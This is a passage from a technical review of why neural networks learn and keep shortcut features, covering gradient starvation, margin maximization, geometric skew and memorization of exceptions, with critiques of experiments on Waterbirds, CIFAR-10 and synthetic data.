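The formula comes from a short calculation. If the shortcut solution has zero training loss, the loss gradient vanishes and, apart from noise, only weight decay moves the parameters. Each step then reduces the squared norm by a fixed fraction, so the time to get from V_s to V_c depends on the logarithm of their ratio.

But this calculation tracks only the norm, so it doesn't show that a network whose norm has fallen to V_c uses the core feature. The starting assumption also fails for cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. As weight decay shrinks the outputs, the loss gradient grows and pushes them back up, so weight decay and the gradient can balance while the network still relies on the shortcut.

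A more basic problem is that the preprint contradicts itself about which solution has the lower norm. It defines the shortcut as the solution with the higher norm, as the theory requires. But to explain why networks find the shortcut first, Truong and Truong write that it has the lower norm and is therefore closer to the small initial weights. They say the same when they extend the theory to large language models. If the shortcut does have the lower norm, weight decay favours it.

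Their main experiments add a coloured border to each image in CIFAR-10. Each of the ten classes has its own colour, which appears on 95% of its training images, so p = 0.05. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on images without borders, measures how well a network does without the shortcut. The theory predicts that weak decay leaves the shortcut in place, intermediate decay displaces it, and strong decay prevents learning.

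| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet18 without normalization | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 with batch normalization | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

For the small network, clean accuracy was as high or higher under weak decay, although a figure caption in the preprint puts the peak in the intermediate range. Under weak decay, the norm grew throughout training with almost no decline, so these networks performed well without the transition that the theory requires. Truong and Truong report that the predicted relation between delay and 1/λ did not hold in this experiment.

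The ResNet18 results fit the prediction better, but they are only accuracies at the end of training. An ordinary benefit of moderate weight decay could produce the same pattern even if the network never abandoned a shortcut. A comparison of normalization methods also counts against the norm as an explanation. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from many images, while group normalization uses statistics from each image separately. At the same intermediate decay, the norm fell by about two thirds from its peak with either method, yet clean accuracy was 78.1% with batch normalization and only 50.5% with group normalization.

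The share of borders that contradicted the label had a much clearer effect. At a fixed weight decay, the small network's clean accuracy was 78.2% when half the borders had the wrong colour and 58.5% when 5% did. With no wrong borders it was 10.2%, about chance for ten classes. This last result agrees with the two-feature calculation for p = 0, but almost any account of shortcut learning would imply it.

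On Waterbirds, Truong and Truong trained the small network with six strengths of weight decay, from 0.0001 to 1. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3%, close to the 6.7% that Sagawa and colleagues measured after a single epoch with a much larger network. So weight decay did not displace the background at any strength. The small network may have been unable to recognize the birds, in which case no amount of decay could have helped.

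The CelebA experiment used smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was highest under the weakest decay, at 89.1%, and fell to 88.0% and 87.0% as decay increased. Under the weakest decay, average accuracy was only about two points higher than worst-group accuracy, so there was little reliance on the shortcut to remove.

Truong and Truong attribute the poor results on these two datasets to a lack of "clean norm separation" between shortcut and core solutions. But their definition of clean separation includes a sharp transition from one to the other, which is part of what clean separation is supposed to predict. It therefore cannot serve as an independent test of when displacement will occur.

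### The cost of a shortcut

The case for displacement requires the core solution to have a larger margin for its norm than any competing solution that fits the training data. Neither the theorems nor the grokking experiments establish that this holds for shortcuts.

This condition is easy to meet when the alternative is memorization, because memorizing requires a larger parameter norm with almost every added example, while a general rule requires the same norm however many examples there are. A network that uses a shortcut has much less to memorize, because the shortcut already fits the majority groups and leaves only the contradicting examples, about 240 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. By the reasoning of Varma and colleagues, displacing a shortcut should therefore depend more on the number of contradicting examples than on the size of the whole dataset.

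The shortcut may also be more efficient than the core feature, as the background was in the two-feature example. Varma and colleagues simulated the corresponding case for grokking, in which the general solution was slower to learn and less efficient than memorization. The general solution never grew, and the test loss stayed high throughout training.

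## The view that the shortcut stays because the gradient runs out

A core solution with a larger margin cannot displace the shortcut if the model never learns the core feature. Under the logistic loss, the gradient for learning that feature shrinks as the shortcut raises the margins of the training examples. Once the shortcut has given an example a margin of 5, any other feature in that example grows about 75 times more slowly than at the start of training.

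*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit every game by following the arrows, and then has no errors left from which to learn chess.

Either the vanishing gradient or path dependence could make such a shortcut permanent. Path dependence means that the final state of a nonlinear network can depend on what it learned early.

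### A frequent feature and a rare one

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction r also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class.

The simplest version is a linear classifier with both features on the same scale. Let u be the frequent feature's contribution to the output and v the rare feature's. Both start at zero and grow at the rates

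du/dt = (1 − r) / (1 + exp(u)) + r / (1 + exp(u + v)),

dv/dt = r / (1 + exp(u + v)).

The network learns the rare feature only from examples that contain both features, and learning the frequent feature has already shrunk the gradient from those examples, so v never exceeds ru. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved the same bound for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, under assumptions that keep the two classes from interfering with each other. With r = 0.1, a network that is 99% confident about an example containing only the frequent feature can be at most 61% confident about one containing only the rare feature.

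This bound applies when training stops, and it loosens if training continues. When confidence in the frequent feature reaches 99.99%, the bound for the rare one is 72%, and it rises to 99% when u is about 46. However, v grows more slowly than the bound. In the linear classifier, v is only about 1.8 when u reaches 46, which corresponds to 86% confidence in the rare feature. The ratio v/u falls from about 8% at u = 4.6 to 4% at u = 46.

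The ratio falls because the frequent feature alone can give every example in the class the required margin. The max-margin solution therefore puts no weight on the rare feature, so in this case the small gradient isn't what keeps it out in the long run.

In the same paper's experiment with brightened dogs and darkened cats, the network that classified all the altered pictures correctly got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right. Tachet des Combes and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since the brightness shift appears in every picture and details such as whiskers appear in fewer. But the shift was also a strong and simple signal, so the experiment does not separate the effect of frequency from the effects of feature scale and simplicity.

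### A definition based on the end of training

Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the stopping-time bound with a definition based only on the end point of training. They assume a linearized network, as in the kernel regime. Let M be a matrix in which each row corresponds to one training example and contains the derivatives of the network's initial output on that example with respect to the parameters, multiplied by the example's label. If θ is the change in the parameters since the start of training, and outputs are also measured from their starting values, Mθ lists the margins of all the examples.

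The singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ splits this matrix into independent directions. Row j of Vᵀ is a direction in parameter space, which Pezeshki and colleagues call feature j. The singular value s_j is the strength of that feature, and column j of U lists its weight in each example. The network's response to feature j is

z_j = s_j × (the component of θ along feature j).

Equivalently, z_j is the sum of all the training margins, each multiplied by the weight of feature j in that example.

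The training loss is the summed logistic loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The penalty gives the loss a minimum at a finite θ. Let z_j* be the response to feature j at this minimum. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger lowers the final response to feature j.

Their Theorem 2 states that this happens in a small case with two features, where s_1² > s_2². Each example expresses mainly one feature, but a small coupling δ links the two:

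U = [ √(1 − δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1 − δ²) ].

Each row of U describes one example. In the first row, feature 2 counts slightly against the label. In the second row, the example mainly expresses feature 2, but the strong feature 1 already contributes to its margin, which reduces the example's weight in the gradient. The proof keeps only first-order terms in δ and uses an approximation that holds when λ is small compared with the squared strengths.

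Starvation in this sense is defined at the minimum of the loss, so further training with the same penalty does not cure it. The theorem does not describe how training reaches that minimum. Pezeshki and colleagues solve a related problem with one variable per example, and note that its path may differ from the path of gradient descent, although both end at the same solution. The chess story is about the path training takes, so the theorem does not prove it.

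They also give a numerical illustration with δ = 0.6 and s_2 = 2. As s_1 rises from 2 to 6, the response to feature 2 falls. How much this matters depends on the penalty. Solving for the minimum gives these values for z_2*/z_1*:

| Penalty λ | s_1 = 2 | s_1 = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.01 | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Limit as λ → 0 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

As the penalty vanishes, the solution approaches the max-margin direction, which gives both examples the same margin at either value of s_1. The stronger feature's extra share therefore disappears, but only logarithmically. Once s_1 exceeds about 6.1, the max-margin solution itself shifts towards feature 1. At s_1 = 10, the ratio is 5.3% even in the limit.

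In a linearized network, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies, so unpenalized training converges to the max-margin solution whichever feature the network learned first. A vanishing gradient can therefore delay a feature for an extremely long time, but it can exclude the feature permanently only if the max-margin solution doesn't use that feature either.

The singular directions also need not correspond to properties such as "bird" or "background". In the two-feature example with p = 0.05 and B = 10, they lie close to the shortcut and core features. With B = 1, they are the sum and difference of those features, so neither direction is the shortcut. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes the conditions for starvation as hard to interpret.

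### The two-moon experiment

Pezeshki and colleagues also looked for starvation in a nonlinear network, a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units. They trained it on two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape and used both coordinates. They then shifted the crescents slightly to open a gap of 0.1, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes. On the shifted data, the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate.

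The standard setting used gradient descent on the full dataset for 10,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. The reported boundaries are averages over ten runs, each with new data and new initial weights. Weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), batch normalization, the Adam optimizer, longer training, a different architecture and a different coordinate system all failed to restore the curved boundary. A penalty on the network's outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed as a remedy, restored it.

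So many standard methods failed that the straight boundary is unlikely to be an accident of one training setup. Their failure is weaker evidence about what training would converge to if it continued indefinitely. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective step size by about ten, so 10,000 iterations correspond to roughly 1,000 units of the time used in the two-feature example. Since late changes in direction depend on the logarithm of time, doubling the progress would take about ten million iterations.

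The curved boundary has a larger margin when margin is measured as distance from the data points, but the theorems on late training measure it as output relative to parameter norm. Pezeshki and colleagues themselves note that a network can have the maximum margin in its hidden space and a small one in the input space. The straight boundary could therefore mean either that late training got stuck or that it was already heading for the max-margin solution the theorems describe.

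They also point out that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature remains reliable on new data, ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

### Simple and complex features that predict equally well

Shah and colleagues used a synthetic dataset to rule out the possibility that networks ignore complex features because they cannot learn them. Each of the dataset's 50 coordinates predicted the label perfectly. A single cut at zero separated the classes in the simple coordinate, while in each of the 49 complex ones the classes alternated across five bands, or "slabs".

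To measure reliance on a coordinate, Shah and colleagues replaced its values with values from randomly chosen examples. They then computed the AUC, which measures how well the outputs rank one class above the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Randomizing the simple coordinate reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, but randomizing all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.00. The four networks trained on stacked digits and photographs gave nearly the same result.

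The pattern persisted across optimizers and activation functions, with dropout, and with a penalty on the parameter norm. A wide network used only the simple coordinate even when there were 249 complex ones. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the complex ones with the same number of examples. The networks therefore had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features, so the presence of the simple one must have prevented them from doing so.

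These experiments show what networks rely on by the time they have fitted the data. They provide little evidence about the late phase, because Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, or after 500 epochs. A training example with a loss of 0.01 has a margin of about 4.6. In the two-feature example, most of the late decline in the shortcut's relative size came after the margin had reached that level.

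Morwani and colleagues analysed the limit of training for infinitely wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer, trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy. Their theorem covers a broad family of datasets whose coordinates are independent given the label. One coordinate separates the classes linearly, with all values at least γ from zero. No other coordinate does, but at least one determines the label through a nonlinear rule. Suppose γ is at least 1, on a scale where the nonlinear coordinates are 0 in one class and ±1 in the other. Then, under some further technical conditions, training, if it converges, ends at a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate.

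That classifier has the largest possible margin for its parameter norm. Shah and colleagues wrote that relying only on the simple feature sacrifices margin. This is correct for distances in the input space, but relying on that feature does not necessarily sacrifice margin in the norm that governs late training. In the setting that Morwani and colleagues studied, the shortcut stays because margin maximization itself selects it, and a stronger gradient would not change the outcome.

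Morwani and colleagues also examined networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units, trained on image features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. The effective rank of the hidden layer's weights, roughly the number of input directions it uses, dropped sharply towards the end of training, which suggests that late training concentrated on fewer directions instead of bringing in new ones. On Waterbirds, three directions nearly determined the network's answer. When they combined these directions from one image with everything else from another, the answer matched the first image's label in 91.5% of cases and the second's in 62.5%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the two images often had the same label.) However, the three directions could encode the bird, the background or both, so this result doesn't show that the network kept a shortcut.

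### Early choices that late training cannot undo

In a nonlinear network, a shortcut can also survive when another solution has a larger margin. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied networks with leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a fixed fraction. They first considered linearly separable, symmetric data, in which every input x is matched by an input −x with the opposite label. On such data, any network with the largest possible margin is a linear classifier. With m hidden units and small enough initial weights, gradient flow reaches this classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is 99.8% for ten units.

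In the proof, all examples count equally while the weights are tiny, so each hidden unit turns towards the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, or towards the opposite direction. After that, the layer behaves like a network with only two units. Late training rotates these two into the max-margin direction, but it doesn't create units that point elsewhere. This is harmless on symmetric data, because the best classifier needs only those two.

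A small change to the data makes it harmful. For any linearly separable dataset, let w* be the direction of the max-margin linear classifier. Lyu and colleagues add three points to the positive class. One lies far out along w*. The other two lie a small distance ε from the linear classifier's boundary, far apart on opposite sides of w*. The first point dominates the average early in training, so all the units that matter end up pointing along w*.

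With a straight boundary, the two points near it limit the normalized margin to ε/2. A network with units pointing in different directions could give these points much larger margins by using their sideways distance. But Lyu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), gradient flow from small initial weights converges to the straight boundary. Unlike starvation in a linearized network, this outcome persists even with infinite training time and no penalty.

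A further theorem in the same paper describes such a trap for any homogeneous network trained with the logistic loss. If the parameter direction is close enough to a local maximum of the normalized margin and the parameter norm is large enough, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with exactly the same margin as that local maximum. Late training therefore refines the solution but does not move to a better one elsewhere. Weight decay does not guarantee an escape either, since the theorem on grokking ensures only a KKT point after the switch.

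Lyu and colleagues applied their analysis to data modelled on those of Shah and colleagues. The first coordinate separates the classes by a narrow gap. In the second, negative examples lie at 0 and positive ones at ±1, so separating them takes two cuts. Under suitable conditions on the gap and the class sizes, their theorem predicts that the network uses only the narrow gap, which gives a straight boundary, although two differently oriented units could achieve a much larger margin. Gradient descent converged to this boundary, as predicted, when the initial weights were a thousandth of a common initialization scale.

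In the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, by contrast, the simple coordinate separates the classes widely and gives the largest margin. Their result relies on Chizat and Bach's theorem that an infinitely wide network whose units initially point in every direction reaches the largest margin if it converges. In the networks of Lyu and colleagues, the initial weights are so small that all the units line up before the network has fitted anything. Path dependence therefore varies with width and initial scale, and neither theorem establishes how strong it is in a network of ordinary size with ordinary initial weights.

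### Shortcuts that are sometimes wrong

Defenders of displacement can reply that most of this evidence comes from data in which the shortcut is never wrong. That is true of the two moons, the brightened dogs and the main datasets of Shah and colleagues, which all have p = 0. The two-feature classifier also kept its shortcut when p = 0. When some examples contradict the shortcut, a network that relies on it alone misclassifies them. Each misclassified example has a weight of more than one half in the gradient, so the gradient cannot run out before the network has fitted them.

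This reply also applies to the theorems on path dependence. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version that does not need the three added points, but it requires that the units first turn towards an average direction that classifies every training example correctly. If that direction consists mostly of the shortcut, a single example that strongly contradicts the shortcut violates the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a network would stay with a shortcut such as the background in Waterbirds.

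The reply does not cover another experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which the simple coordinate was unreliable. In a tenth of the examples, that coordinate was close to zero and carried no information about the label, so predictions based on it alone were wrong for about 5% of all examples. The complex coordinates, now with seven slabs each, still predicted every label. Fully connected networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only 94% to 95% on new data. Randomizing the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. An extensive search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, even though networks trained on the complex coordinates alone reached 100%.

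These networks apparently memorized most of the exceptions but kept relying on the simple coordinate. The exceptions were mild because the simple coordinate was near zero in all of them, whereas the background in a photo of a gull in a forest strongly suggests the wrong label. Still, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds ended in a similar state. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, large majority margins also slow the learning of the core feature, even though some examples contradict the shortcut.

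Once a network has memorized the examples that contradict the shortcut, it no longer makes the training errors that would keep the gradient large. The weights of those examples in the gradient shrink along with all the others. If these examples still have the smallest margins, late training concentrates on them, but it can widen their margins by strengthening the memorization as well as by learning the core feature.

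## The view that margin maximization favours the shortcut

Memorizing the examples that contradict a shortcut can delay learning of the core feature, and it can also lead margin maximization to favour the shortcut. This can happen when memorization takes little parameter norm, because a classifier that combines the shortcut with memorization may then have a larger margin for its norm than one that uses the core feature. If it does, the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut, and further training moves a linear classifier towards that solution.

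This view can mean that the classifier relies on the shortcut at the end of training, or that its reliance on the shortcut increases during late training. These claims need separate evidence, because a classifier can still rely on a shortcut at the end even if training steadily reduced the shortcut's share of the decision.

### Geometric skew

In the two-feature example, the core feature was a single number, always +1 or −1, so fitting every example did not require a larger norm than fitting one. Real core features are less uniform. For example, an animal's shape is spread over many pixels, and some animals are harder to recognize than others.

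Nagarajan and colleagues measured how the norm of the max-margin classifier changes with the size of the training set. They used a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and turned each image into 50,000 random features. The norm grew with the number of images, and the same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10. Nagarajan and colleagues take this growth as given, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult images.

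Let N_all be the smallest norm with which the core inputs alone give every training example a margin of at least 1. Let N_min be the smallest norm with which they give every minority example that margin without putting any majority example on the wrong side. As before, b is the shortcut's contribution to the output, which equals its weight times its scale B.

A classifier that ignores the shortcut needs the norm N_all. To build an alternative, give the shortcut a weight of 1/B, so that b = 1. Majority examples then have a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. Next, add the core weights that fit the minority, multiplied by two. This raises every minority margin by at least 2 and lowers no majority margin below 1. All the margins are now at least 1, and the squared norm is

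4 N_min² + 1/B².

If this is less than N_all², the max-margin classifier must give the shortcut some weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between N_min and N_all a geometric skew. Their Theorem 1, stated informally for B = 1, bounds the shortcut's contribution in the max-margin classifier:

1 − 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ b ≤ N_all/N_min − 1.

When fitting the minority requires very little weight norm, b must be close to 1 or larger, so the shortcut supplies all or nearly all of the required margin. When fitting the minority requires as much norm as fitting the whole dataset, b must be zero.

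Both bounds follow from comparing norms. For the lower bound, if the shortcut contributes b, the core inputs must still give every example a margin of at least 1 − b, which requires a norm of at least (1 − b)N_all. This cannot exceed the norm of the alternative classifier above. Leaving out the 1/B² term, which is small if B times N_all is large, gives b ≥ 1 − 2N_min/N_all. This is stronger than the published bound, because a ratio below 1 is smaller than its square root. For the upper bound, the core inputs must give minority examples a margin of at least 1 + b, which requires a norm of at least (1 + b)N_min. This cannot exceed the max-margin classifier's norm, which is at most N_all.

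If N_min is a tenth of N_all, then b is at least 0.8, and for a majority example with a margin of 1, the core inputs contribute at most 0.2. Changing that example's background to the contradictory one lowers its margin to −0.6 or below. In the two-feature example, N_min equals N_all, so the theorem gives b = 0, which matches the direct calculation. A single contradicting example was enough to remove the shortcut from the limit in that case. With a geometric skew, the number of contradicting examples affects both the limit and how long training takes to approach it.

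A shortcut can also consist of many weak features. Nagarajan and colleagues consider D shortcut features, each matching the label somewhat more than half the time. If D is large enough, the sum of these features has the right sign on every training example, so the combined shortcut has no minority group. With 10,000 features that each match the label a little over 60% of the time, the max-margin weight vector on them is at least ten times as long as the weight on the core feature.

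### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the theory by adding one shortcut input, equal to +100 or −100, to the MNIST features. Its magnitude was about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector. On the test images, the shortcut always had the wrong sign. As they raised the share of training images where the shortcut had the right sign from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. Two classes of CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. This is direct evidence about the end point, because they tested the max-margin classifier itself instead of a network that might still have been approaching it.

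For neural networks, they used a rougher measure, the distance between the final and initial weights. This distance grew with the size of the training set for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate. With Adam and a decaying learning rate, the distance levelled off, which they attribute to the decay.

They then drew coloured lines over the CIFAR-10 images. Each of the ten classes had its own pattern of lines, which appeared on half of its training images, while the other half had patterns from other classes. When the patterns no longer correlated with the classes, a ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 10 points or more.

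Another experiment shows that a model can learn a shortcut from a feature that doesn't predict the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the label, making nearly all the training images bluish and 0.1%, about 20 images, greenish. A ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least 20 points on greenish test images. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

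Their explanation is that the blue and green channels contain the same picture at different strengths. The sum of the channels is the same for both tints, but the difference is a copy of the picture that is positive in bluish images and negative in greenish ones. A linear rule that recognizes cats from the difference therefore works for bluish images and tends to give the opposite answer for greenish ones.

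The network results are weaker evidence for geometric skew than the max-margin results are. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a "statistical skew", in which gradient descent comes to rely on the shortcut early and takes very long to reduce that reliance, and this could cause similar drops in accuracy. They also extend an argument about linear classifiers to networks informally.

### Memorizing the exceptions through noise

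The core inputs in these experiments contain both the digit's general shape and details unique to each image, so a classifier can use them to recognize a digit or to memorize an example. Puli and colleagues separated these possibilities with data in which the core feature equals the label, the shortcut equals B times the label in 90% of examples and −B times the label in the rest, and the remaining d − 2 inputs are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature can separate the classes with a weight norm of 1.

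Let k be the number of training examples, out of n, that contradict the shortcut, and let a be the core's contribution to the output. Their Theorem 1 states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the max-margin classifier has

b > a

with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that n > N₀, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k).

Margin maximization favours the shortcut only if the shortcut is right often enough, there are enough noise inputs to memorize the exceptions, and the shortcut feature is large enough to need only a small weight. On new examples that contradict the shortcut, the margin is then Gaussian with a negative mean, a − b. The classifier therefore gets fewer than half of them right, even though it fits all the training data.

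The proof constructs a classifier that ignores the core feature. To set the weights on the noise inputs, it multiplies the noise vector of each of the k contradicting examples by that example's label, adds up the results, and scales the sum by a small number γ. The sum includes each contradicting example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about d, so that example's margin rises by about γd. For the other examples, the sum contains only unrelated noise, which changes their margins by random amounts of about γ√(kd). The increase grows in proportion to d and the random changes only in proportion to √d, so with enough noise inputs the classifier can memorize the contradicting examples while barely changing the margins of the others.

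With b = 1, the exceptions start at a margin of −1 and need to gain 2, so γ is about 2/d. The squared norm of the whole classifier is then about

4k/d + 1/B².

This is the earlier formula for geometric skew with N_min² = k/d. Puli and colleagues complete the proof by using convex duality to show that every classifier with a ≥ b has a larger norm.

The argument also works with fewer parameters than training examples, because the noise inputs are needed only to fit the k examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A linear classifier with 298 noise inputs can fit random labels on at most about 600 examples. With an added shortcut that is right for 90% of the examples, it can fit about 1,170. A classifier with 300 weights can therefore fit 1,000 examples without using the core feature. Whether the max-margin classifier does so depends on the weight norm this requires.

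### How much noise the argument needs

The theorem doesn't settle that question for datasets of ordinary size because its constants are too large. The proof puts C₁ at about 5.6 million, so with 1,000 training examples and a single exception, the guarantee begins at about 45 million inputs. Covering even one exception with fewer parameters than examples would require about 110 million training examples.

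A standard result on Gaussian matrices, Gordon's comparison inequality, gives much sharper values when n and d are both large. For n = 1,000, p = 0.1 and B = 10, the max-margin solution is approximately:

| Inputs d | Core a | Shortcut b | Accuracy on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | above 99.9% |
| 800 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 46% |
| 3,000 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 4% |

The max-margin classifier starts to rely more on the shortcut than on the core at about 750 inputs. It can therefore rely mainly on the shortcut at ordinary sizes, with fewer parameters than examples, as Puli and colleagues argue. With 300 inputs, however, memorization requires too large a norm. A weight vector of norm 1 on the core gives every example a margin of 1, whereas the best combination of shortcut and noise with the same norm gives a margin of only about 0.1.

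### The 50,000-epoch experiment

Puli and colleagues used these settings, with 300 inputs, in their main experiment. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new ones with the correlation reversed, so that the shortcut was right in only 10% of them. The classifier fitted all the training data, with a final loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was under 40%. Early in training, it got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new minority examples. Test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 epochs.

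Puli and colleagues attribute this to the max-margin solution. But according to the table, the max-margin solution for these data relies almost entirely on the core feature and would classify nearly every test example correctly. The very low loss shows that training did not get stuck before fitting the data, but it does not show that the classifier was approaching the max-margin solution in the Euclidean norm.

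The optimizer may explain the result. Puli and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, when they repeated the experiment with weight decay, and Gronich and Vardi's theorem suggests that Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the largest single parameter. In that norm, 298 noise weights count no more than one core weight, so memorization adds little to the norm. The corresponding calculation gives a shortcut contribution about eight times the core's, with accuracies of roughly 85% on the majority and 20% on the minority, fairly close to the measured 90% and 30%. Also, ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 could not have reduced the loss to anywhere near 10⁻⁹ in 50,000 full-batch steps. If the main run used Adam or a variant, the experiment still supports the view that margin maximization favours the shortcut, but for a different margin from the one in Puli and colleagues'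 theorem.

The weight-decay version of the experiment used 800 inputs. A penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%. Smaller penalties had little effect, and larger ones lowered accuracy below the level reached without a penalty. Puli and colleagues explain that when the norm is limited, the classifier can reach a lower loss by combining the shortcut with noise than by using the core feature. Weight decay removed memorization in the grokking experiments, but here it increased reliance on the shortcut.

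The same failure occurred in a case the theorem does not cover, a two-layer network with 200 hidden units trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs each. After 40,000 epochs, its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰, but its test accuracy was below 40%. A linear classifier would need about 770 noise inputs to fit these data without the core feature. The network had only 98, so it presumably memorized the exceptions through nonlinear combinations of those inputs.

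In their preprint, Puli and colleagues conclude that a bias towards the max-margin solution "is unsuitable" for tasks in which a core feature determines the label. In the abstract of the conference version, they say only that it "may be unsuitable". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) objects that shortcut learning also occurs with squared loss, so margin maximization cannot be its only cause.

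### Why shortcuts are often cheap

Puli and colleagues' argument requires the shortcut to have a large scale B. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied a closely related property, availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label in training. Amplifying a feature or repeating it across many inputs makes it more available.

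Hermann and colleagues used synthetic data with two features. The core feature gave the right label for 90% of examples, and the shortcut was no more reliable but more strongly amplified. Since neither feature was perfect, even the best possible classifier used both. They therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did.

When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks preferred it even if it was less predictive than the core. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as strongly as the core, excess reliance on it increased with the number of layers. Networks with ReLU or tanh units also relied on the shortcut more than linear networks trained on the same data did.

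Hermann and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation using very wide two-layer networks. In their analysis, linear networks are not biased toward the more available feature, while ReLU networks are when the two features are equally predictive. However, they approximate the ReLU network's kernel by a quadratic function, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size.

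Experiments on images show how a background can be a large-scale feature in practice. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours as the two features. A ResNet18 relied too heavily on the larger shape, and when that shape was four times the size of the other, it did so even though the larger shape was less predictive. On Waterbirds, accuracy on images whose backgrounds contradicted the label improved when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or turned the background grey.

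These networks were trained with squared loss, the synthetic ones for 100 epochs. The results therefore show which features networks prefer, but not which solution margin maximization leads to or whether reliance on those features rises late in training. The finding that linear models are nearly unbiased also does not apply to the max-margin classifier. With squared loss, amplifying a feature leaves the predictions of the best linear fit unchanged, because a smaller weight compensates for the larger input. The max-margin classifier minimizes the size of its weights, so it favours features that need less weight for the same margin. Amplifying a feature has this effect, as in the two-feature example with p = 0.

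### Whether reliance rises during late training

None of the theorems above shows that late training increases reliance on the shortcut. In the data model of Puli and colleagues, late training reduces that reliance, even when the shortcut dominates the final classifier.

When gradient descent starts from zero, the weights of a linear classifier are a sum of training examples, each multiplied by its label and by the total weight it has had in the gradient so far. Let W_maj and W_min be these totals for the majority and minority examples. Then

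a = W_maj + W_min,

b = B² (W_maj − W_min).

The ratio b/a therefore depends only on B and on the minority's share of the total weight. At the first step all examples have equal weight, so this share is p and the ratio is B²(1 − 2p), which is 80 for p = 0.1 and B = 10. As the shortcut grows, the minority examples have smaller margins on average and therefore larger weights in the gradient, which lowers the ratio.

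The max-margin classifier is also a weighted sum of training examples. With 3,000 inputs, the minority examples make up 10% of the data but carry about 47% of the total weight. The shortcut then contributes about five times as much as the core (b/a ≈ 5), down from 80 times at the start. More training will not reduce this ratio much further, so the displacement is partial.

The best evidence for a late rise in shortcut reliance comes from neural networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in which both parts predicted the label. The networks' reliance on each part varied during training, but with enough iterations they relied mainly on the digit, the simpler part. As in the similar experiment by Shah and colleagues, the digit predicted the label correctly in every training example, so the data did not discourage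 this shift.

LaBonte and Muthukumar describe a shortcut that competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it. But their main theorem covers a shortcut that is as strongly correlated with the label as possible. Their network also never finishes fitting a fixed training set, so the result does not concern the late phase of training.

Other observations count against this view, such as the shift from colour to digit in the Colored-MNIST experiments of Li and colleagues. Adding Gaussian noise to those images increased reliance on the colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. The network may have used the noise to memorize the exceptions, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. In the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was much higher after 300 epochs than after one, which suggests that reliance on the background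 fell overall. Those two measurements do not rule out that reliance fell at first and rose again once the network had fitted the training images.

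## Examples that contradict the shortcut, and what remains of it afterwards

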